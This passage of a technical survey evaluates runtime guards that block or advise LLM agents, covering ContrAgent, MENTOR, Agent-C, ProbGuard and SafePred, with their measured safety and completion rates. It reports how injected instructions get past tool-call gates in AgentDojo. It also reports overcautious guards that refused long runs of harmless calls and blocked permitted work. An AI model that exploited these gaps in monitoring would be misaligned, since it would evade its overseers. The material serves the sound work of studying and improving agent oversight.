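ContrAgent is the clearest test of sound blocking on agents because it refuses a call only when the call makes a violation permanent. Xiao and colleagues tried it live on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. Each task has a standard operating procedure that permits the user's request in some cases and forbids it in others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per field and three trials.

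| Guard | Success on permitted tasks | Correct blocking on forbidden tasks | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

All three guards stopped most of the forbidden requests, and they differed mainly in how much they disrupted permitted work. The judge blocked so much that three quarters of the permitted tasks failed. With ContrAgent, the success rate on permitted tasks was almost the same as with no guard.

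Late refusal suits this benchmark. The procedures set conditions for an action such as a refund, and all that matters on a forbidden task is that the action doesn't happen, so a gate can wait until the agent proposes it. The refusal also includes the rule that blocked the action and, where possible, what to do first, so the agent can meet the missing condition and try again.

The averages don't show that ContrAgent lowers success on some tasks. On tasks with one or two constraints, success was 78% with ContrAgent and 93% without a guard. On tasks with ten or more, both reached 100%, whereas an agent with the procedure in its prompt reached 18%. In healthcare, where ContrAgent reduced success from 90% to 83%, Xiao and colleagues blame the agent, which could have retried after the refusal but didn't. That is fair, but the customer still doesn't get a service that the policy permits.

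Switching to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, helps separate the gate's contribution from the agent's. With the procedure in the prompt, correct blocking fell from 94% to 45% because the weaker model didn't follow the procedure reliably. With ContrAgent, correct blocking stayed at 98%, but task success fell from 90% to 68% because a gate can't give the agent the skill to finish a task.

### Sound for the formula, fallible for the policy

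A sound gate can still cause false blocks if its formal rules mistranslate the company's policy. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models through the same contracts and counted how many runs labeled safe by the benchmark would have been blocked. The rate was below 1% for 19 models and highest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 4.5%. Because the gate doesn't rely on predictions, each of these blocks reflects a disagreement between the contracts and the benchmark about what the procedure allows.

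Missed violations were more common. Across 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the contracts caught about 75%. To check whether misread events were to blame, Xiao and colleagues gave the gate perfect information about the most influential one, whether the goal action had succeeded, but the catch rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They conclude that the missed runs broke rules that the contracts don't cover. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live trial, the replay caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. This is far below the live result of 98%, so the live figure may be a poor guide to other tasks.

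A rule that translates the policy faithfully can also interrupt successful runs. Xiao and colleagues also scored recorded runs from τ²-bench, the family of customer-service tests that includes the airline tasks. All three of its policies forbid an agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 did so in 97–99% of the runs that reached the right result. A gate enforcing this rule would have made sound refusals in nearly all of those runs.

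The team's replay of AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, shows where a gate on tool calls has nothing left to block. The contracts refuse an action with outside effects if its target, such as a recipient's address, appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's request, and is not one of the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, this rule reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and would have blocked 0.8% of legitimate work.

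Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others got it to put the attacker's text in its reply. Better look-ahead would not help with these attacks, because the gate never receives an action that it could refuse. The remaining 18% used tool calls whose arguments were all legitimate values.

Two features of the replay favour the gate. The list of legitimate targets comes partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed gate wouldn't have. The replay also ends each run at the first refusal and counts the attack as stopped, whereas a live agent might have tried another route. Ending the run early also makes the gate look worse on legitimate tasks, because a blocked agent can't recover. Even so, with GPT-4o as the agent, the gate led to only one fewer legitimate task being completed and cut successful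 attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%. A classifier that detects injected text cut successful attacks slightly further, to 7.95%, but the agent then completed only 41.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 72.6% without a defence.

### Obligations call for advice as well as refusals

MENTOR is closer to the full sound test because it represents the task itself as an obligation. In Anand and colleagues' main example, a travel agent must check the distance before booking, must not book a flight under 500 km, and may book business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy seat is left. The agent could comply with these rules by checking the distance and stopping, so the formal policy also requires that the requested booking succeed before the run ends.

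Besides checking that a compliant run still exists, MENTOR identifies which calls make progress towards an open obligation. When it refuses a call, it quotes the relevant passage of the manual and suggests a permitted call. For instance, if an agent tries to book a train too early, MENTOR suggests checking the distance first. After a permitted call, MENTOR reminds the agent of what it still has to do.

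Agents often made no progress after refusals without such advice. In one task, a user wanted business class on a short flight but had no urgent reason for it, so the agent should have booked economy. AgentSpec, a rule-based guard that suggests no alternative, blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent booked nothing. DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge compliance, refused 50 calls in a row from one agent, including harmless lookups. It required a user confirmation that the manual required only for other tasks. The agent repeated the same three calls until it ran out of steps.

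Anand and colleagues measure reliability with Pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. The results below are for two commercial models on MANTRA, a benchmark of work governed by written manuals.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
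| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Every figure rose, but the standard errors were 5 to 8 percentage points, so the smallest gains could be chance. On a second benchmark, AgentOrca, smaller models gained most. With MENTOR, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in all five attempts on 76% of the banking tasks, up from none without it. The larger Qwen3.6 rose only from 82% to 90%.

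The closest thing to a test of how much the advice contributes is a comparison of MENTOR and AgentSpec in which the same procedure was used to write the rules for both. On the operations tasks, Qwen3 8B had a Pass^5 of 28% without a guard, 19% with AgentSpec's refusals and 58% with MENTOR. Refusals alone seem to have made this model perform worse. But Qwen3.6 scored 77% with AgentSpec and 70% with MENTOR, so a stronger agent may work out for itself what to do after a refusal. It is also hard to attribute the differences to the advice alone, because the two systems differ in what their rules can express.

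Advice can't guarantee that an agent meets its obligations. Because MENTOR doesn't let an agent finish with an obligation open, an agent that keeps ignoring the advice could go on failing forever. On MANTRA, Anand and colleagues therefore let the agent finish after 25 calls even if obligations remain open, and end the run after 40 calls.

MENTOR's refusals also depend on a language model that labels free text, such as the user's request and some tool results, with the events that the rules mention. When GPT-4.1 did the labelling, agents based on Qwen3 8B succeeded in three runs out of three on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B did it, they did so on 2%. This is far worse than having no gate, since the same agent alone passed the harder test of five out of five on about a third of these tasks. The formal check was as sound as before, but it was checking mislabelled events.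 A small model trained for labelling did nearly as well as GPT-4.1, so the weakness is fixable.

### When the solver can't decide

Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), implements the sound check directly. For each proposed call, it combines the history, the call and the policy in one logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any completion of the run satisfies it. The researchers considered blocking a call whenever any continuation would violate the policy, but rejected this as too strict because that continuation may never happen. The policy can require later actions, such as closing every file the agent opens.

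Agent-C allows a call if the solver finds a completion that satisfies the policy. Otherwise, it discards the call and has the model generate another. It does this even when the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, so it can refuse a call without proof that every continuation violates the policy. ContrAgent instead errs toward permission, because it relies on formula progression and allows a call if its simplifier misses a contradiction. Of the two, only ContrAgent's approach preserves soundness in the sense used here, but some of its refusals come late.

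Kamath and colleagues report no violations of the formal policy in any of their tests of Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of ordinary retail tasks within the rules with Agent-C and 76.5% without it. In 17 retail scenarios where a user pushed for something forbidden, the user's success rate fell from 29.4% to zero. But on airline tasks with Qwen3 32B, AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%).

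### Nobody has counted the early refusals in these tests

An early refusal, such as refusing the legal hold while a copy exists, blocks an action that breaks no rule by itself. The evaluations of ContrAgent, MENTOR, SOTERIA and Agent-C report how many tasks succeeded and how many violations occurred, but not how many refusals were early, so the practical value of sound look-ahead in these systems is unmeasured.

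The proof shows that none of the refusals in the AgentDojo replay was early, because the contracts only prohibit certain calls and the agent may always stop. In the worked examples elsewhere, each refused action would also have broken a rule the moment it ran. Kamath and colleagues show a refused order lookup before the customer has identified herself, and Anand and colleagues show refused bookings and a refused attempt to finish with the booking still open.

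Exceptions are most likely in MENTOR's tasks, because their policies combine prohibitions with obligations. A researcher could count these exceptions with little extra work by checking, for each refusal in the logs, whether the refused action itself completed a breach or only made a later one unavoidable.

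## Estimating the chance of a violation from past runs

A sound gate lets the office agent read a customer record because the agent could still stop without sending anything outside. This decision doesn't depend on how often agents go on to send something. A company that logs its agent's runs can count how often that happens, and a gate can use the counts to estimate the probability of a violation after each step.

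### From a log to a number

The method starts from the same kind of yes/no facts that a sound monitor tracks. For Rule A, the only fact that matters is whether the agent has read a customer record. At every moment, a run is then in one of four states: no record read, record read, finished, or broken. Researchers call this reduction "abstraction".

Suppose the logs contain 200 steps that agents took in the state "record read". In 10 of them the agent sent something outside, in 30 it finished, and in 160 it did something that left the state unchanged, such as a web search. Each step therefore leads to a violation with probability 0.05, to a lawful finish with probability 0.15, and back to the same state with probability 0.80. The states and these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

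Let *r* be the probability that a run now in the state "record read" ever breaks Rule A. The next step breaks the rule, ends the run lawfully, or leaves the agent where it was, with the same risk *r* as before. So

*r* = 0.05 + 0.80*r*,

which gives *r* = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25. The harmless steps drop out of the result.

With more states there is one such equation for each, and a computer solves them together. Suppose an agent that hasn't read a record reads one with probability 0.1 at each step and finishes with probability 0.3. A quarter of runs then read a record, and a quarter of those violate the policy, so the risk at the start is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. A gate with a threshold of 0.1 lets the run begin but refuses every attempt to read a record, because reading one would raise the risk to 0.25. Three out of four of these refusals are false blocks. A gate with a threshold above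 0.25 would never refuse a read. The chain assigns the same risk to every read, so the gate must refuse all of them or none.

The 0.25 is the risk when nothing stops the agent. If the gate also enforces Rule A directly, it can refuse the outside message when the agent proposes it, and the risk after reading a record falls to zero. An early estimate is more useful when the gate can't refuse the last step before a violation.

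### How ProbGuard builds its chain

*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) applies this calculation to agents that run on language models. The paper was posted in August 2025 and revised for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference, under the name ProbGuard. One of its examples is a household robot that must never run a microwave with a fork inside. Two facts, whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on, give four states, and a fifth marks the end of the task. The estimated probability of ever reaching the hazard is 0.04 when the fork is outside and the microwave is off, and 0.34 once the fork is inside. With a threshold of 0.05, ProbGuard lets the robot begin and intervenes after it has put the fork in.

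ProbGuard checks the state the robot has already reached. A gate that acts before each step would instead look up the state the proposed action would lead to, and would block the robot from putting the fork in.

The designer writes the requirement in a logic for probabilities over time, here as P<0.05 [F hazard], where F means "eventually". A program called a probabilistic model checker then solves the equations, which takes about 430 milliseconds per check. Because the chain has few states, ProbGuard can instead compute every answer in advance and look it up during the run. Each lookup takes roughly 5 to 28 milliseconds.

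Violations are often rare in the logs, and a transition that never appears there would get a probability of zero. Wang and Sun therefore use Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant to the count of every possible transition. They leave out transitions that make no sense, such as reversing something irreversible.

With little data, the constant added to each count can determine whether the gate refuses a step. Suppose the office logs contain only 20 steps after a record was read, with four lawful finishes and no outside message. The raw estimate of the risk is zero. Adding 1 to each count raises it to 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17, so a gate with a threshold of 0.1 would refuse every record reading even though the logs contain no violation. The estimate would fall below the threshold only after nine lawful finishes. With a constant of 0.1, the same four finishes give a risk of about 0.02.

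### What the guarantee requires

ProbGuard's statistical guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated risk is within ε of the true risk, provided the logs contain enough steps from every state. The 2025 paper gives an example with a chain of ten states, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. One state has 400 recorded steps, but the guarantee requires about 1,087, so the designer must collect more runs.

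The proof in the revised version requires more observations, because a small error in the probability of a single step can become a large error in the eventual risk. Suppose that in the office example the true probabilities are 0.06 for a message and 0.14 for a finish. The true risk is then 0.30, so errors of 0.01 in the step probabilities have produced an error of 0.05 in the risk. Estimating the risk to within 0.05 would require step probabilities accurate to about 0.01. The number of observations needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so an accuracy of 0.01 per step takes about 25 times as much data as an accuracy of 0.05. The revised proof measures this amplification with a "conditioning number" and divides the permitted error by it.

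The experiments used 30 recorded runs per task, but the guarantee requires at least 185, and in some cases as many as 100,000. The thresholds in the results below therefore apply to a score that the guarantee doesn't cover, and a score of 0.1 may not mean that one run in ten ends in a violation. The score can still be useful if it ranks dangerous states above harmless ones, which the experiments test more directly.

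### Household robots: most of the gain comes from stopping work

The household tests used SafeAgentBench, a simulated home, with tasks that could lead to hazards such as metal in a microwave. When the risk reached the threshold, ProbGuard either halted the run or re-prompted the agent, telling it why its state was risky and asking it to reconsider. For comparison, Wang and Sun tested AgentSpec, the rule-based guard that intervenes only when a violation is imminent.

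| Guard | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Completed runs lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| AgentSpec | – | 19.79% | 59.38% | 0 |
| ProbGuard, halting | 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.91 |
| ProbGuard, halting | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.95 |
| ProbGuard, halting | 0.3 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.10 |
| ProbGuard, halting | 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.29 |
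| ProbGuard, re-prompting | 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.44 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. At a threshold of 0.1, for example, halting prevented 38.03 unsafe runs in every hundred and lost 48.96 completed ones.

These ratios measure lost benign work only if completed runs were also safe. The 2025 paper warns that a run can reach its goal and still be unsafe. Without a guard, the shares of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100% apart from rounding, so any overlap would require an equal number of runs that were neither. A large overlap is therefore unlikely, though the totals can't rule it out. If some completed runs were unsafe, the ratios overstate how much benign work was lost.

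A guard that halted a random share of runs at the start would lose 59.38/40.63, or 1.46, completed runs for each unsafe run it prevented. ProbGuard's halting loses slightly fewer at every threshold.

At low thresholds, the estimate seems to pick out unsafe runs hardly better than chance. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 left 2.60% unsafe and 10.42% completed. Randomly halting half of the runs that got through at 0.3 would have left 2.60% unsafe and 10.16% completed.

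AgentSpec halved the unsafe runs without losing any completed ones, so it did better on both measures than halting at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7. Halting was safer than AgentSpec only at 0.3, where the robot finished about a third as many tasks as it did without a guard. This fits the results for tool-using agents, where a refusal at the last moment was often enough.

Of the ways to use the estimate, re-prompting lost the fewest completed tasks, because a warned agent can find a safe way to finish. The 80.4% task completion reported in the abstract of the 2025 paper is a share of what the unguarded agent completed. As a share of all runs, it is 47.74%. Compared with AgentSpec, re-prompting prevented 5.72 more unsafe runs per hundred but completed 11.64 fewer, or about two lost completions for each extra unsafe run prevented. It also left 14.07% of runs unsafe, compared with 2.60% for halting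 at the same threshold. Wang and Sun conclude that the warnings and the way the agent reflects on them need to improve.

### Cars: long warnings and many false alarms

The driving tests measured how early an alarm would sound in seven simulated scenarios. The car broke a traffic law in five of them and crashed in the other two.

| Threshold | Scenarios with a warning | Warning time | False alarms on safe runs |
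|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |
| 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 1 of 7 | 0.35 s | 0% |

At 0.3, the alarm also sounded on every safe run, so it can't help a driver distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones. The 2025 paper nevertheless describes these results as perfect prediction, with warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead. An alarm that sounded at the start of every journey would also have a perfect detection rate, and its warning times would be the longest possible. At 0.7 there are no false alarms, but nearly all of the warnings are lost too. The result at 0.5 is more informative because a quarter of the safe runs passed without an alarm, but one of the warnings came only a hundredth of a second before the violation.

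The estimates for one crash scenario, a left turn across traffic, help explain the pattern. The car's risk of an eventual crash is 41.58% when it is moving and nothing with right of way is ahead, 47.15% when it is almost stationary and nothing is ahead, and 56.78% when it is moving and a vehicle with right of way is ahead. All three risks exceed 0.3, only one exceeds 0.5, and none reaches 0.7.

Surprisingly, an almost stationary car has a higher estimated risk than a moving one. Wang and Sun suggest that there may be hidden objects, and that moving confidently on a clear road may reduce the danger somewhat. A simpler explanation is that a car that has barely moved may still have the whole junction to cross. The chain records which states come before crashes, not what causes them, so speeding the car up just to lower the estimate would be a mistake.

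### Comparing a step with the safest alternative

With a fixed threshold, every available step can be too risky for the gate to permit. If a car is already sliding towards a wall, braking, steering and doing nothing may all have a risk above 0.1, and refusing all three does not help. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, encountered this problem before language-model agents existed. They call a gate on the learner's actions a "shield".

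Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a relative threshold. For each available action *a*, let *v*(*a*) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it, and let *v*\* be the smallest of these values. The shield permits *a* if

δ · *v*(*a*) ≤ *v*\*.

(This δ is unrelated to the δ in ProbGuard's guarantee.) With δ = 0.5, the shield permits any action with up to twice the lowest available risk. With δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. Suppose three actions have risks of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.80. With a fixed threshold of 0.1, the shield blocks all three, while with a relative threshold of δ = 0.5 it permits the first two. A relative threshold always permits the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action it can take.

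The value *v*(*a*) gives the risk if the agent makes the safest possible choices from then on, whereas ProbGuard's chain gives the risk if the agent behaves as it did in the logs. In the office, after the agent has read a record, every action except the outside message has a value of zero, because the agent can still finish lawfully. Under Rule A, the shield therefore refuses only the message, as a sound gate does. The risk of 0.25 applies only if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the logs.

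Relative thresholds also have a weakness that matters for office work. If the safest action has zero risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk at all, for any δ above zero. In the earlier example, the legal department places a hold between an export and its deletion in one run out of a thousand. Exporting therefore has a risk of 0.001 and not exporting has none, so the shield blocks every export. A fixed threshold of 0.01 would permit them. A shield could also use the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. A ratio is of little use when an agent can stop without breaking a rule, because stopping is then a zero-risk option. Ratios are better suited to cars and robots in motion.

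Jansen and colleagues measured how often a learning program won at Pac-Man during 300 training games. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose from 4% to 40%. With three ghosts it rose from 1% to 7%, and with four the program never won, with or without the shield. The shield checked only ten steps ahead, which was too few to keep several ghosts from encircling the player. The researchers chose a short horizon partly because the probability of an eventual violation is often 1, and partly because errors in the model add up over time.

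Fixed thresholds are still used where a safe action is usually available. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions according to a chosen threshold. One test world has a slippery floor beside lava, and the threshold determines how far from the lava the learner must stay. Without a shield, the learner learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

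### Small permitted risks can add up

Limiting the risk of each step need not limit the risk of the whole run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show this for relative thresholds in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains in which an agent chooses among actions). We can picture their small example as a drive in three stretches. On each of the first two, the driver can take a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. The last stretch has an unavoidable 10% chance of a crash.

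The safest route has a total risk of 10%. Taking the first shortcut and driving as safely as possible afterwards has a risk of 19%, which a shield with δ = 0.5 permits because it is less than double the minimum. The comparison is the same at the second shortcut, so the shield permits it too. A driver who takes both shortcuts has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, chance of crashing, nearly three times the minimum.

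Suppose the gate uses a fixed threshold for the risk of a violation if the agent acts as it usually does. This limits the overall chance of a violation, provided the risk estimates are correct and halting breaks no rule. The gate lets a run begin only if its risk is below the threshold, and halting the run later can only reduce that risk. Re-prompting doesn't guarantee this limit, because the agent may continue despite the warning. At a threshold of 0.1, 14.07% of household runs were still unsafe with re-prompting. With halting, the share of unsafe runs stayed below the threshold at every setting, but at 0.5 and 0.7 so did the unguarded robot's share, which was 40.63%.

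Enforcing this limit can block agents that are within it, and Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can avoid such false blocks in general. Suppose a company tolerates violations in up to half of all runs, and a coin toss decides whether an agent gets task 1 or task 2. In either task, the agent can follow the rules or break one. An agent that breaks a rule in only one of the tasks stays within the limit, but an agent that breaks a rule in both exceeds it. When an agent in task 1 proposes to break a rule, the shield can't determine what the same agent would have done in task 2. If the shield permits the violation in both tasks, it lets through the agent that exceeds the limit, but if it refuses in either task, it blocks an agent that was within the limit.

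A shield therefore has to rely on an assumption about the runs that didn't happen. Heck and colleagues built an optimistic shield, based on the agent acting as safely as possible elsewhere, and a pessimistic one, based on the worst case. In their tests, the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. It doesn't guarantee that the overall limit will be met. The pessimistic shield does, but it permitted only what a shield with no tolerance for added risk would have. A third design starts from such a strict shield and goes through recorded decisions one by one, permitting each if the worst case still stays within the limit. It is safe and more permissive, but it may need very many recorded decisions.

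### What the old runs must have in common with the new one

An estimate from logs applies to a new run only if the few facts the chain tracks capture what affects the chance of a violation. Suppose one in four of the office runs that read a record began with a request to email the customer's data to an outsider. In those runs, the agent sends the message with probability 0.2 per step and never finishes before sending it. In the other runs, it finishes with probability 0.2 per step and never sends anything. On average, each step leads to a message with probability 0.05 and to a finish with probability 0.15, as before.

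Reduced to one fact, the logs look the same as if every run had a 25% risk of a violation. But each run has a risk of either 1 or 0, and anyone who looked at the request could tell which. A gate that also tracked whether the request asks for an outside message could refuse a quarter of the readings and cause no false blocks. More data would not reveal this, because 0.25 is already the correct average. ProbGuard's guarantee doesn't cover the problem either, since it measures how close the learned chain is to a true chain over the same states and assumes that such a chain describes the agent.

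However, tracking extra facts requires more data, because each new yes/no fact can double the number of states, and every state needs enough recorded steps of its own.

The past runs must also come from similar tasks. Wang and Sun learn a separate chain for each task or environment, and name this as a limitation. This suits a robot that heats food every day, but an office assistant may never receive the same request twice. They did not test ProbGuard on personal-assistant benchmarks such as AgentDojo because, they say, fixed goals and predictable tools make violations there easier to predict. The results above come from simulated homes and roads, so they don't show how well the method would work on email, files and payments.

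Finally, the agent must stay the same. A new model, a changed prompt or an additional tool can change its behaviour abruptly, and an attacker who plants instructions in a web page is trying to produce behaviour that the logs don't contain. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes observing the agent as it runs and continuously estimating the probability of failure. This could help with gradual change, but a gate that halts runs also prevents the collection of data about how they would have continued. If it blocks every attempt to read a record, the logs will never show what a newer and perhaps better agent would have done next.

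If nobody has made a request before, there may be no comparable runs to count. The forecast then has to come from something that can read the request itself, such as another language model.

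## Asking a language model to forecast the violation

The gate gives a language model the task, the steps so far, the policy and the proposed action, and asks it to forecast what will happen next and which rules that would break. Given the request to email a customer's balance to an outside accountant, the model could predict a breach of Rule A before the agent reads the record.

Researchers call a model in this role a "world model". It has to predict both how the action will affect the files, accounts and machines it touches, and what the agent will choose to do afterwards. ProbGuard's counts combine the two in one number. A language model has learned a lot about how software behaves, so it may predict effects that aren't in any log. It has less information for predicting a particular agent's later choices.

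### How SafePred turns a forecast into a refusal

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, February 2026) presents a gate of this kind for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Its main example is an agent that has to set up Python for a project. A careful agent would create a separate environment for the project. A weaker one may instead change the Python version that the whole system uses. The project's code then runs, so a gate that judges only the immediate effect would probably allow the change. But package managers and important services depend on the system's version, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the system.

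This harm follows even if the agent does nothing else. To refuse the change, a gate needs information about what else on the machine depends on Python. A sound gate has this information only if its designer wrote those dependencies into its model of the system, whereas a language model may already have it.

For each proposed action, SafePred works as follows:

1. The language model predicts the short-term effect, meaning what will change on the screen.
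2. It predicts the long-term effect: whether the action moves the task forward, creates an obstacle, does something irreversible or departs from the user's goal.
3. It lists the rules that these effects would break and explains why, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score exceeds 0.7, the gate refuses the action and returns the explanation with a suggested alternative. The agent then revises its plan and proposes another action.

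SafePred's long-term prediction is a short summary rather than a simulation of each later step. Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable because errors build up and an attacker can change what is on the screen at any point.

The score measures how serious the predicted violations are, so 0.7 isn't a probability threshold in the sense used so far. In the paper's four worked cases, every refused action scored 0.8 and every permitted action scored 0, so any threshold from 0 to just under 0.8 would have led to the same decisions.

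One of these cases depends on predicting the agent's next choice. The agent has written a script and is about to run it with administrator rights. The model predicts that when the system asks for a password, the agent will type the word "password", which would break a rule against arbitrary decisions. SafePred blocks the action and advises the agent to let the user type the password, and the agent then waits at the prompt.

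SafePred also enforces a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal. In another case, an agent that has to create a bookmark folder keeps clicking the same button without progress. SafePred gives this a score of 0.8 and suggests opening the bookmark manager. The advice is useful, but the repeated click harms nobody, so refusing it could be a false block under a policy limited to safety. SafePred's role is thus partly to help agents complete their tasks, which affects how its results should be interpreted.

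### What SafePred gained, and where

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, which covers desktop work, and 84 from WASP, which tests web agents against planted instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the forecaster ran on the newer Qwen3-Max. HarmonyGuard, the strongest alternative in the table, also used Qwen3-Max and corrected the agent, but it judged only the current step. All figures are percentages of tasks.

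| Guard | OS-Harm: within policy | OS-Harm: completed | OS-Harm: both | WASP: within policy | WASP: completed | WASP: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 | 51.2 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 92.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 | 58.3 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 23.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 67.9 |
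| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 96.4 |

SafePred came first in every column. The "both" columns are the most informative, because an agent can't do well there by refusing to work.

However, these results provide little evidence about delayed harm. All the WASP attacks and 56 of the OS-Harm tasks count as short-term risks. The unguarded agent already stayed within the policy on 41 of the 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks. SafePred and the general safety prompt each raised this to 44, but the agent with the safety prompt completed only one of the tasks.

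SafePred completed 11 of these 44 long-term tasks, or 25%, since it completed 35 tasks overall and 24 of those were short-term. The paper gives the long-term rate as 35.0%, which can't be right because no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage. That figure is the rate for all 100 tasks. The unguarded agent completed 10 of the long-term tasks. So on the tasks that motivated the design, SafePred completed one more task than the unguarded agent and kept three more runs within the policy. Chen and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

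Much of the gain in completed work seems to come from a strong model's advice. When the team replaced Qwen3-Max with a small model it had trained on forecasts, 94% of OS-Harm runs stayed within the policy, but completion was 23%, about the same as without a guard, even though the small model's training had included OS-Harm tasks. As a detector, SafePred was only slightly better than its rivals. It labelled 90.6% of recorded WASP steps correctly, against 89.5% for HarmonyGuard and 89.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a safety classifier. SafePred flagged 4.5% of the safe steps, and the classifier flagged 2.5%.

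SafePred nearly doubled the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) used per OS-Harm task, from about 133,000 to 248,000. The average time rose from 79 to 233 seconds, about the same as with HarmonyGuard.

### Forecasts as advice and forecasts that block

End results like these don't show whether the forecasts were right or whether the agent used them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) examined both questions in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They ran the same agents in three ways: with no forecaster, with a forecaster the agent could consult and was free to ignore, and with a gate that checked the agent's proposals against a forecast and sent back those it rated too risky. The prediction method followed SafePred's, and the same model normally acted as both agent and forecaster.

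The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a set of office-like workflows with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use. The safety score starts at 100 and falls each time the agent breaks one of these rules. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional | Safety: blocking | Completion: no forecast | Completion: optional | Completion: blocking |
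|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Blocking raised the safety score for all four agents and lowered completion for three, but the amounts varied a lot. Qwen's safety score rose 8.3 points and its completion fell 1.2, while GLM's safety score rose 10.1 points and its completion fell 8.4. The smallest differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues measured the unguarded Qwen agent again when they paired it with other forecasters, and its safety scores were 76.81, 77.40 and 78.79. Gemini's safety gain of 2.7 points is not much larger than that spread.

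Optional forecasts did little to improve safety, and two of the four agents scored lower with them. The agents consulted the forecaster in 25% to 47% of runs. After a consultation they changed the proposed action about nine times in ten, but 0% to 20% of those changes were recorded as turning an unsafe action into a safe one.

The traces show why advice can fail. In one run, an agent asked the forecaster about a compliance report it was about to file. The forecaster found no violations, the agent took this as approval, and the benchmark then recorded a breach of an access rule. Agents without a forecaster sometimes anticipated risks themselves, such as one that switched off an electric fan before cleaning it.

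The average digital task took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts, 288,000 with optional forecasts and 850,000 with blocking, which is 6.3 times as many as without forecasts. Blocking uses more tokens because every refused proposal leads to a new proposal and a new forecast, and each of these calls repeats the history and the policy.

Zhao and colleagues also used IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks, where blocking took 3.2 times as many tokens. On IS-Bench they could measure how often a run both reached its goal and passed the safety checks. Without forecasts, the agents reached the goal in 78% to 99% of runs, but did both in only 20% to 28%. Blocking raised the rate of doing both from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but lowered it for the other three agents, by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen, 1.5 for GPT and 7.1 for GLM.

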